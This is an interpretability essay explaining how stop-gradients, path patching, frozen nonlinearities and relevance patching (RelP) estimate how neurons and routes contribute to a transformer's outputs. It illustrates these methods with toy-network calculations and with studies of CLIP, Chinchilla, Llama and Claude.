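where $\mathcal{P}(n,m)$ is the set of paths from $n$ to $m$, and $\partial v_k / \partial v_j$ is the slope of one step, from value $v_j$ to the next value $v_k$.

ReLU networks are the simplest case, because each neuron is either active or outputs zero. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) states as a lemma that the gradient of one neuron with respect to another is the sum, over all active paths between them, of the product of the weights on each path. A path is active if every neuron on it is active, so one inactive neuron removes the path from the sum, however large its weights.

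In the toy network, $C$ is inactive at $a = 2$, so only the direct path and the path through $B$ contribute to the gradient.

A stop-gradient sets the slopes through a block to zero, which deletes every path that uses the block. The other paths keep exactly the same values, since backpropagation still takes every slope at the activations recorded on the clean run. (Kramár and colleagues delete the paths through one layer at a time in GradDrop, a correction for cancellation.)

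Balduzzi and Ghifary also split the computation of a ReLU network into two steps. The first determines which neurons are active, and is highly nonlinear. The second computes the output from those neurons by matrix multiplication, and is linear. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible sets of active neurons, each of which defines a linear function. The gradient describes the function for the clean input, so it leaves out the fact that a patch can change which neurons are active and therefore which function applies.

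Most language models use smoother nonlinearities, so their neurons are rarely completely inactive. But a path through a nearly flat part of a nonlinearity contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

### Decomposing the toy network by route

We measure each route's true contribution by patching $a$ from 2 to 0, first with $B$ and $C$ held at their clean values of 1.5 and 0, then with them free to change. The stop-gradient procedure estimates the same quantities from slopes at $a = 2$.

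| Left unfrozen | True effect on $M$ | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| $B$ | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| $C$ | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| $B$ and $C$ | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The true contributions are therefore $-2$ by the direct route, $+1.2$ through $B$ and $+0.5$ through $C$. The gradient gives $-2$, $+1.6$ and 0.

The direct estimate is exact because $M$ is linear in $a$ when $B$ and $C$ are constant. The gradient overestimates the contribution through $B$ because it treats $B$ as falling by 2 along with $a$, when $B$ can fall by only 1.5 before reaching zero.

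The error for $C$ is more misleading. The route from $a$ through $C$ contributes $+0.5$, which is larger in magnitude than the total effect, yet unfreezing $C$ doesn't change the estimate at all. $C$ is inactive on the clean input, so there is no active path through it, but the patch switches it on.

Taking the gradient on the corrupted run would detect the route through $C$ but miss the one through $B$, which is inactive at $a = 0$. So if unfreezing a block doesn't change the estimate, we can conclude that small changes to the neuron don't affect the output through that block, but larger changes might.

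Scoring whole layers can hide this kind of error. If $B$ and $C$ were in the same MLP layer, we would unfreeze them together and estimate a contribution of 1.6. The true value is 1.7, so the estimate would look accurate even though it missed one route completely and overestimated the other.

### Path patching

The true values in the table come from a small example of path patching, the interventional counterpart of the stop-gradient procedure. The experimenter holds some later components at their recorded values and recomputes the others, instead of blocking gradients.

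In a transformer, we can even send the change into a single later component. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain how. Since the residual stream is a sum, we can change only what component $B$ receives from component $A$ by replacing $B$'s input $x$ (before normalisation) with

$$x - A(p_{\text{original}}) + A(p_{\text{intervention}})$$

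where the last two terms are $A$'s outputs on the original prompt and on the prompt that supplies the replacement. All other components still receive $A$'s original output. For a neuron, this means adding $(n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}})\,w_u$ to the input of one chosen block.

Path patching measures the real effect of the change, so it would detect the route through $C$. But it takes a forward pass for each neuron and each choice of route, which requires even more compute than activation patching. The gradient version can score all neurons and help researchers choose which routes to test. Since it misses routes that are inactive on the clean run, researchers should also path-patch any low-scoring routes they need to rule out.

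### The order of unfreezing

In the toy network, $B$ contributes the same amount whether we unfreeze it before or after $C$, because neither neuron feeds into the other. In a transformer, however, later blocks take input from earlier ones, and some paths go through several blocks.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified transformer that has two attention layers, no MLPs and fixed attention weights. If $x$ is the input vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices that the two layers apply, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the output is

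$$xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U$$

The first term is the direct path. The second goes through layer 1, the third through layer 2, and the fourth through both. With both layers frozen, a gradient includes only the direct path. Unfreezing layer 1 adds the second path, and then unfreezing layer 2 adds the third and fourth. The fourth path appears only once both layers are unfrozen, so if we unfreeze layer 2 first, it counts towards layer 1 instead.

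We can see how much this matters by replacing $C$ in the toy network with a neuron $D$ that takes input from both $a$ and $B$:

$$M = a - 0.8B + 0.5D, \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(a - 0.5), \qquad D = \text{ReLU}(a + B)$$

For the same patch from $a = 2$ to $a = 0$, the gradient estimates are $-2$ for the direct path, $+1.6$ through $B$ alone, $-1$ through $D$ alone, and $-1$ through $B$ and then $D$.

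| Order | Contribution assigned to $B$ | Contribution assigned to $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| $B$, then $D$ | +1.6 | −2.0 |
| $D$, then $B$ | +0.6 | −1.0 |

The total is $-2.4$ in both cases, but the contribution of $D$ doubles if we unfreeze it second. Path patching has the same problem, giving $B$ a contribution of $+1.2$ or $+0.45$ depending on the order.

Each order groups the paths differently. If we unfreeze the earliest block first, each block's contribution contains the paths for which it is the *last* stop before the output, which helps us find the blocks that change the logits directly. If we start from the end of the model, each block's contribution contains the paths for which it is the *first* stop after the neuron, which helps us find the blocks that respond to the neuron directly. We could also average the contributions over all possible orders. For gradients, this would split each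 path's value equally among the blocks on it, but an exact calculation would take a lot of compute.

Path patching results can depend on the order in which we release neurons, even when no path goes through both blocks. Suppose the metric includes the product $BC$ of two neurons' activations. If a patch changes both neurons, part of the effect comes from the product of the two changes. Path patching assigns that part to whichever neuron we release second, while the gradient omits it.

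Bushnaq and colleagues found layers that seem to work in sequence when they studied how their model closes an angle bracket. On the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating the output of the layer 1 attention block at the last position reduced this to 0.015, and doing the same for layer 2 reduced it to 0.02. The two losses add up to nearly twice the original probability. Some of this happens because probabilities cannot fall below zero, but their attribution scores also suggest that layer 1 supplies information that layer 2 uses to look for the opening bracket. It would make little sense to assign each layer a percentage of the behaviour.

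### Finding individual paths

Scoring every path separately, instead of unfreezing whole blocks, is difficult because there are so many paths. Each additional block doubles the number, since a path can either go through the block or skip it. A neuron in the first layer of an 80-layer transformer has 158 attention and MLP blocks after it, so there are more than $10^{47}$ paths even if we count each block as a single step.

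Du and colleagues describe earlier work by Lu and colleagues (2020) that scored paths one by one. Lu and colleagues looked for "influence paths", the paths that carry most of the gradient on average over a set of inputs. They computed the influence of 40,000 paths in a small two-layer recurrent language model. When they applied the idea to BERT the following year, they had to use an approximation that might not find the right paths.

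Ordinary backpropagation adds the contributions of paths where they meet. Du and colleagues keep only the largest contribution, which gives the value of the strongest path without listing every path. The running time still grows only in proportion to the number of connections. They applied this method to BERT on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject in number. In the last self-attention layer, the strongest path went mainly through the keys (the vectors that an attention head compares with a query to decide where to attend) of the subject's tokens.

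The strongest path can be a poor measure of a neuron's overall influence. In the original toy network, the direct path is the strongest, with a value of 1, but the path through $B$ cancels most of it, leaving a total gradient of 0.2. Du and colleagues therefore also compute an entropy, which measures whether the gradient is concentrated on a few paths or spread over many.

### A large direct effect with little total effect

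The toy neuron $a$ has a direct effect of $-2$ and a total effect of $-0.3$. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a large model, Chinchilla 70B, when they studied how it answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option, from A to D. They measured the effects of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not individual neurons.

Lieberum and colleagues found each unit's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix and measuring how far it raised the correct letter's logit above the average for the four letters. The model normalises the residual stream before the unembedding, and they held the scaling factor at its recorded value. The calculation leaves out every later block, so it is equivalent to freezing them all. They identified 45 units (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) that together produced 80% of the positive direct effect.

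They then patched each of these units and let the rest of the model respond. The total effects were only loosely correlated with the direct effects. One head in layer 30 had a high direct effect, but its median total effect over 1,024 prompts was zero. Patching it still had a significant effect on some prompts.

In the opposite case, a head in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect. Path patching showed that the head affects where certain later heads attend, and that those heads then raise the logit of the correct letter. A researcher who looked only at direct effects could easily underestimate this head's influence.

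It is unclear why the head in layer 30 had so little total effect. Later components might cancel its contribution whenever the model answers such a question, or they might compensate only when an experimenter patches the head (self-repair). Part of the reason may be that the direct effect measures the head's entire output, while the total effect compares its outputs on two different prompts. Lieberum and colleagues warn that combining activations from two prompts may have unintended effects, and they could not explain why almost every unit had a negative total effect when the right answer was B. They decided not to use total effects to remove units from their list.

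Still, these results are a good reason to measure a component's total effect before calling it important because of its direct effect. If the two differ, unfreezing later blocks in turn can suggest which ones counteract the direct effect.

### Neurons in CLIP

Many measures fall between the direct effect and the total effect, each including some routes and leaving out others. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, use one of these to study individual neurons. CLIP is an OpenAI model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, so that a picture of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". Its image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus a "class token" that it uses for the output.

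The usual measures, direct effects and single-neuron ablation, reveal little about CLIP's neurons. The direct effects of the MLP layers are nearly constant across images. Many neurons encode the same concept, so when one is ablated, others make up for its loss.

They therefore measured what they call the second-order effect: the neuron's contribution to the output by way of exactly one later attention head. For neuron $u$ and image $I$, it is

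$$\phi_u(I) = \sum_{h} \sum_{i} n_{u,i}(I)\; a_{h,i}(I)\; P W_h w_u$$

The first sum is over all heads $h$ in later layers, and the second is over the tokens $i$. The neuron's activation at token $i$ is $n_{u,i}$, and $a_{h,i}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from the class token to token $i$. Here $w_u$ is the neuron's output vector, $W_h$ is the matrix the head applies to it, and $P$ projects the result into the space shared with text. Only the activations and the attention weights depend on the image.

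This is stricter than freezing the MLP blocks and unfreezing all the attention blocks, which would also let in paths through two or more heads. It also freezes the attention weights at their recorded values, so it excludes any influence the neuron has on *where* a head attends. With those weights fixed, the expression is linear in the neuron's activation, and the calculation needs no gradient. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which the paper handles separately.)

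To test whether these effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues took one layer at a time, replaced the effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 images, and measured how well CLIP could still classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In a 12-layer version of CLIP, accuracy dropped most when they did this to layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects.

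Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. On the other images, replacing the effect with its average made little difference to accuracy, but doing so on only the 100 images where it was largest caused a significant drop. The effect also pointed in roughly the same direction across images, so replacing it with a multiple of one fixed vector, plus a constant, barely reduced accuracy.

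They then compared second-order effects with what they call indirect effects. These correspond to total effects as defined earlier, because they measured them by replacing the neurons' activations with averages and letting the whole model respond. For layer 9, the comparison gave:

| | Second-order effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after mean ablation | 29.6% | 52.3% |
| Variance explained by one direction | 48.2% | 11.0% |

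Removing only some of the routes did more damage than removing all of the neurons' image-specific activity. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to self-repair: later components can compensate for a change to the neurons themselves, but not for subtracting the second-order effect from the output.

Self-repair is a plausible explanation, but cancellation could produce the same pattern. If the neurons' other routes normally oppose the second-order route, removing all the routes would do less damage than removing only the second-order one, even if no component adapted to the ablation. The toy network has no mechanism for self-repair, yet its direct effect is much larger than its total effect. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the other routes already oppose the second-order route on unmodified images.

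The larger drop also doesn't make the second-order effect a better measure of how much the neurons matter. Accuracy is 52.3% when the neurons in layer 9 stop responding to the image. The second-order effect is more useful for showing what a neuron contributes. It lies mostly along one direction in a space shared with text, so Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate that direction as a combination of a few words or phrases. One neuron's list included "snowy" and "frost". Other neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, and the researchers used these overlaps to generate images that CLIP misclassified.

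### Direct effects between internal components

The same technique can measure the direct effect of one internal component on another, instead of on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues use it this way to trace a computation through a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They study pieces of its weight matrices, which they call subcomponents, instead of neurons. A subcomponent's activation measures how strongly the matrix's input matches the direction that subcomponent responds to.

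An ordinary gradient between two subcomponents would include every route between them. To keep only the direct one, Bushnaq and colleagues put stop-gradients on all subcomponents other than the source. The attribution from a source $c'$ to a target $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'} \, g_{c'}$$

where $a_c$ and $a_{c'}$ are their activations and the asterisk marks the stop-gradients. The last factor, $g_{c'}$, is the source's causal importance, a learned number that is zero if the model can do without that subcomponent on the given input. Apart from this factor, the score is the gradient times the activation, so it estimates the effect of setting the source to zero.

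A direct contribution can connect subcomponents that are several layers apart, because the residual stream can carry it past the layers in between. The stop-gradients preserve that route and remove any that go through other subcomponents.

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The attributions suggest two main routes to this prediction. One carries gender information from "princess" to the next position through attention in layer 3. The other starts at the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns like "her". Bushnaq and colleagues tested the strongest link in the first route by ablating the attention subcomponent at the end of that link, and the model's top prediction changed to "his".

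Like other gradient estimates, these scores are limited because they summarise a nonlinear interaction in one number. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that this number holds only for the input used to measure it. A saturated attention head, for example, can have a small gradient even though a larger change would affect it.

The strongest routes are also only part of the computation. When the researchers kept six subcomponents, which match the two main routes almost exactly, and ablated everything else, "her" had a probability of 0.895. But when they chose the ablation amounts to do as much damage as possible, the probability fell below 0.0005. Those amounts would matter little if the six subcomponents performed the whole computation. With a larger set of 150 subcomponents, the same test left the probability at 0.443.

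## What changes when only the nonlinear parts of downstream layers are frozen?

Freezing a whole block removes every path through it. A milder option is to freeze only the part that makes the block nonlinear, so that a neuron's influence can still pass through. Most nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the input. For example, an attention head multiplies the information it moves by its attention weights. Freezing the factor while letting the signal vary makes the step linear.

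These are the rules that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use for Meta's Llama 3 models:

| Operation | What it computes | What is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \text{mean}(x^2)}$ | The denominator |
| SiLU | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | The gate $\sigma(x)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | The attention weights $A_{qk}$ |

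RMSNorm divides each block's input vector by its root-mean-square size, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ included to prevent division by zero. SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies its input $x$ by a gate, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which lies between 0 and 1. An attention head's output at position $q$ is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_k$ from positions $k$. The head computes the weights by comparing the query vector at $q$ with the key vector at each $k$ and applying a softmax.

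To implement these rules, we apply a stop-gradient to the factor instead of the block's whole output. For a step of the form $y = f(x)\,x$, the ordinary slope is

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = f(x) + x f'(x)$$

and freezing the factor $f$ keeps the first term and drops the second. In terms of paths, $x$ influences $y$ both as the signal and through the factor, and the stop-gradient deletes the path through the factor. A neuron's score then includes what later blocks do with its contribution at their present settings. It leaves out any change the neuron makes to those settings.

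### SiLU at x = 2

At $x = 2$, the gate is 0.881 and SiLU outputs 1.762. The ordinary slope is 1.091, and the slope with the gate frozen is 0.881. We can compare the two by using each to predict what happens when $x$ changes:

| New value of $x$ | True change in output | Ordinary slope | Frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −1.762 |
| 1 | −1.031 | −1.091 | −0.881 |
| 3 | +1.096 | +1.091 | +0.881 |

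The ordinary slope is the slope of the tangent to the curve at $x = 2$, and it is more accurate than the frozen slope for a change to 1 or 3. The frozen slope is the slope of the line from the origin to the same point, so it is always exact for a change to 0. For a starting value of 2, the two are equally accurate at a new value of about 0.63.

The ordinary slope can have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of setting an input to zero. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and at $x = -2$ its slope is $-0.091$. From this slope, we would predict that raising $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.182, but the output actually rises by 0.238. The frozen slope, 0.119, gives exactly 0.238.

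Freezing the gate is a good choice for estimating the effect of zero ablation, but it doesn't always improve estimates of the effect of activation patching, where the replacement value is rarely zero.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) points out that freezing a ReLU's gate doesn't change the slope, because the gate stays at 0 or 1 near the current input. In the toy network, where $B$ and $C$ are ReLU neurons, the estimate would still miss the route through $C$, because $C$'s gate is 0 on the clean run.

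Satkiewicz and colleagues address this by replacing the 0-or-1 gate with a smoother one in the backward pass only, which gives an inactive neuron some credit. On three image classifiers, their version of the gradient scored better than the ordinary gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons. Two of the three networks use ReLU, so the gains on those two must come from the smoother gates rather than from freezing.

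### Why freeze the denominator?

Normalisation links every part of the residual stream to every other part. For example, a vector with entries 3 and 1 has a root-mean-square of about 2.24, so RMSNorm outputs 1.34 and 0.45. If we set the first entry to 0, the root-mean-square falls to 0.71, and the second output rises from 0.45 to 1.41 even though its input hasn't changed.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) treats this rescaling as a form of self-repair. When we ablate one component, normalisation amplifies the others, which can partly compensate for the loss. Ordinary gradients include this compensation, so they can make the component seem less important than it is. Freezing the denominator removes the compensation from the gradient.

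The ordinary gradient causes a further problem when we divide an output among its inputs. Doubling the whole vector also doubles the denominator, so the output of RMSNorm stays the same (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$). The gradient in the direction of the vector is therefore zero, so the products of gradient and activation sum to zero over the entries. In the example, the first output is 1.34, but the entry of 3 gets a score of 0.134 and the entry of 1 gets $-0.134$. With the denominator frozen, the scores are 1.34 and 0. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss of credit under the ordinary gradient "relevance collapse".

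Still, the rescaling is a real effect of a patch, and activation patching includes it. A single neuron is one of many contributions to the residual stream and usually changes the denominator only slightly, so leaving out the rescaling should add little error. The error could be larger when we patch many neurons together. Researchers had been freezing denominators for some time before RelP. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a widely used trick for dividing a logit among a model's components.

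### The half rule for products

Freezing doesn't remove every nonlinearity, because a model may multiply two signals that both depend on the same earlier neuron. This happens in the gated MLP blocks of Llama and many other recent models, where each neuron is a product:

$$n_u = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot v_u^{\text{gate}}) \; (x \cdot v_u^{\text{up}})$$

Here the vectors $v_u^{\text{gate}}$ and $v_u^{\text{up}}$ come from two weight matrices. With the $\sigma$ inside SiLU frozen, the neuron's activation is still a constant times the product of two linear functions of $x$.

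Ordinary gradients count such a product twice. In $3 \times 2 = 6$, the slope with respect to the 3 is 2, so gradient times activation gives the 3 a score of 6. The 2 also gets a score of 6, for a total of 12. The half rule divides the gradients by two, so each factor gets 3 and the scores sum to 6.

Edin and colleagues give an example in which the query and key both depend on one input, $X = 3$. The query is $Q = 4X = 12$, the key is $K = 5X = 15$, and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero would lower the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is $3 \times (4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5) = 360$, which has to be halved to give the right answer.

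As with the frozen gate, this is exact only for a change to zero. If $X$ falls from 3 to 1, the product falls by 160, but the ordinary gradient predicts 240 and the half rule predicts 120. For small changes, the ordinary gradient is nearly right, and the half rule gives about half the true value. If $X$ falls from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary gradient predicts 12 and the half rule predicts 6.

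The half rule also underestimates the effect of changing only one factor. Replacing the 3 in $3 \times 2$ with zero reduces the product by 6, but the rule gives that factor a score of only 3. The rule is better understood as a way to share credit between factors than as an estimate of what each does alone.

### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, is attribution patching with these rules built into the backward pass:

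$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron after we freeze the nonlinear factors and halve the gradients through products. It needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently at about the same time.

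The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods for explaining a network's output in terms of its input. These methods divide the output's value among the units in the previous layer, then divide each unit's share among the units in the layer before that, and so on back to the input. Their guiding principle, conservation, is that the shares at every layer should add up to the same total. Conservation fails when relevance collapse loses credit or double-counted products create it.

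Arora and colleagues prove that the rules for Llama 3 conserve total attribution. With the factors frozen, attention and RMSNorm are linear, so their output equals the sum of each input times its gradient. The gated MLP is quadratic, so doubling its input multiplies its output by four. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the sum of each input times its gradient is twice the output. Without the half rule, the attribution would double each time a path went through a gated MLP.

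Conservation is a weak guarantee about any single neuron's score, because even a rule that gave all the credit to one arbitrary neuron would conserve the total. The proof also covers only gradient times activation, which corresponds to replacing the activation with zero. When RelP instead multiplies by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, the scores need not add up to the patch effect.

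We should be equally careful about the claim that a frozen model reproduces the original. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that freezing the softmax, normalisation and activation terms makes several families of language models linear, and that the resulting linear map reconstructs their output almost exactly. *DePass* (2025) freezes attention scores and MLP activations to divide a transformer's computation into additive parts without loss. *DifFRACT* (2026) does something similar for image-generating transformers, adding constants so that the frozen attention blocks match the original outputs to within rounding error.

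These reconstructions are accurate on the input that supplied the frozen values, but they may not stay accurate after an intervention. For example, SiLU with its gate frozen at $x = 2$ gives the correct output of 1.762 there, but at $x = 1$ it gives 0.881 instead of 0.731. A frozen model is useful for dividing up a computation that has already happened, but we still have to patch the original model to find out what would happen if a neuron changed.

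### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use frozen factors to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes from a prompt to its next token. They build these graphs from learned features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks with only a few units active at a time. The researchers note that the rest of the method would also work with neurons.

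When the researchers replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, they build a local replacement model that adds the transcoder's errors back as constants and freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from that prompt. On that prompt, the local model's activations and logits match the original model's exactly.

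The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. When computing this derivative, they put stop-gradients on the attention weights, the denominators and the outputs of all the MLP blocks. An edge therefore shows a direct effect, which can go through attention heads but not through other MLP blocks. Influence by way of other features appears as a chain of edges. Because everything along an edge is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its input.

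For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path led to features for saying that word's first letter and then to the output. "National" had little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that this word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

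They also warn that the local replacement model may produce the same outputs as the original model through a different mechanism. To test this, they changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as predicted from the graph. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

### The objection about attention

Freezing attention weights can completely hide the influence of a neuron whose role is to direct attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0. The first position's attention score equals the activation of a neuron $n$, and the second position's score is 0. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of $\sigma(n)$, which is also the head's output.

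If a patch lowers $n$ from 2 to 0, the output falls from 0.881 to 0.5, a change of $-0.381$. The ordinary gradient underestimates this change as $-0.210$. With attention weights frozen, the estimate is exactly zero, because the neuron affects the output only through those weights.

Edin and colleagues object to freezing attention weights because doing so may discard crucial information. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic similarly concluded that the missing information made their own graphs useless for many prompts.

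One prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly follows with "Sally". In the original attribution graph, a strong edge ran from features on the word "Sally" directly to the output. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that word rather than any other.

#### Explaining attention scores

Kamath and colleagues fill the gap by explaining the attention scores separately. A head's score for a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ (before the softmax) is $x_q^\top W_{QK} x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If we write each residual-stream vector as a sum of features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j f_j$, then the score becomes a sum over pairs:

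$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$$

(The full expansion also has terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture.) Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend to that position. The expansion is exact, so this step needs no gradient.

They also need to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. Since the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, they use features at every layer, so that an edge between neighbouring layers goes through only one layer of attention. Each head's contribution is then a single term that they can compute directly. However, edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so these edges may hold only near the original input.

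For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, researchers found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the word "Sally", but only when calculating attention scores in selected heads. Claude then predicted generic aunt names instead.

This required intervening on about 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves when their attention weights aren't frozen.

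In another example, almost everything of interest was in the attention scores. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traced the answer back to fairly generic features on the word "banana", with no clear reason for the difference. But the information came through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query side of these heads' calculations changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

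The method explains attention scores better than attention weights. The softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores at all positions, so a head may attend to one word because something lowered the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects by inspecting the scores at other positions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

#### Other approaches

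Explaining attention in two stages predates Anthropic's graphs. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first traced influence through GPT-2 small with attention weights fixed. They then attributed the important attention scores to pairs of features, and could repeat the process for the attention that produced those features.

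They used this to study how the model predicts "M" after "Web" when "WebM" has already appeared in the text. The head that copies "M" finds it by matching a "Web" feature at the current position with a feature at the earlier "M" that marks the previous token as "Web".

Edin and colleagues instead let gradients pass through the softmax, but flatten the attention weights during the backward pass. They do this to detect attention scores that look unimportant individually because the head can get the same information from several positions. A neuron can also get credit for changing where a head attends, which it can't when the attention weights are frozen.

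### Neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues ran the most direct test of these rules on neurons, using Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark by Marks and colleagues in which a model must choose the verb that agrees with the subject. A simple pair of prompts is "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Other pairs put words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the correct verb is "have" and would be even if the nearer noun were singular.

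For each of four sentence templates, the researchers scored every neuron on 300 training pairs, averaged the scores, and took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 held-out pairs by mean-ablating all other neurons and measuring the logit difference between the two verb forms. They scaled the result so that the full model scores 1 and the model with every neuron ablated scores 0. On this scale, an ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

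These tests used the original model, with nothing frozen. RelP chooses neurons based on a linearised version of the model, so a good result on that version might only have confirmed that the scores add up.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of coordinates of the MLP block's output. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that output coordinates lack. But circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to re-express activations using a few active features) were somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits.

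RelP closed this gap. Circuits of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. RelP also found smaller circuits when the researchers withheld the second prompt of each training pair and used zero as the replacement value.

That last result fits the theory, because the frozen gate and the half rule are exact for changes to zero when taken one step at a time. RelP's advantage with paired prompts is more surprising. Arora and colleagues applied all the rules together, so their experiment doesn't show which one was responsible. In separate tests, Edin and colleagues found that freezing the normalisation denominator and halving products together improved results much more than either did alone.

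The test behind the figure of 200 neurons may understate how much a method loses by giving neurons no credit for directing attention. Attention heads weren't candidates for the circuit, so they kept running throughout. If the reference sentences for the mean ablation share a template, the ablated neurons probably also still carry enough information about the sentence's layout to direct attention to the right words.

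An earlier experiment seems to contradict this result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied three of the same templates to a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. They needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of its behaviour, but only about 100 sparse-autoencoder features to explain most of it. However, they followed the set-up of Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of this kind used the MLP block's output coordinates rather than its hidden activations. The two studies therefore probably counted different things as neurons. In Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful when the circuits were made of neurons.

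### Connections between the neurons

A circuit also includes the connections between its neurons, so Arora and colleagues tested whether RelP could find those. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and gave each possible edge a weight:

$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}}{n_t} \; \text{RelP}_t$$

Here $\text{RelP}_{s \to t}$ is the part of target neuron $t$'s activation attributed to source neuron $s$, $n_t$ is the target's activation, and $\text{RelP}_t$ is the target's own score for the metric. For example, if the target has an activation of 3 and a score of 0.6, and the source accounts for 1 of the 3, the edge weight is 0.2.

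They compared three ways of computing these weights. The first used integrated gradients with ten steps. The second used RelP with additional stop-gradients on all the MLP layers between the two neurons, which measures the source's direct effect on the target. The third used RelP without those stop-gradients, which measures the total effect, including effects that pass through other neurons. For each method, they kept the edges with the largest weights and removed any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

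RelP with the additional stop-gradients did best, reaching a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, but it also says there are up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it at least 20%. The 10% may come from counting all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 neurons, although influence can run in only one direction between any two of them.

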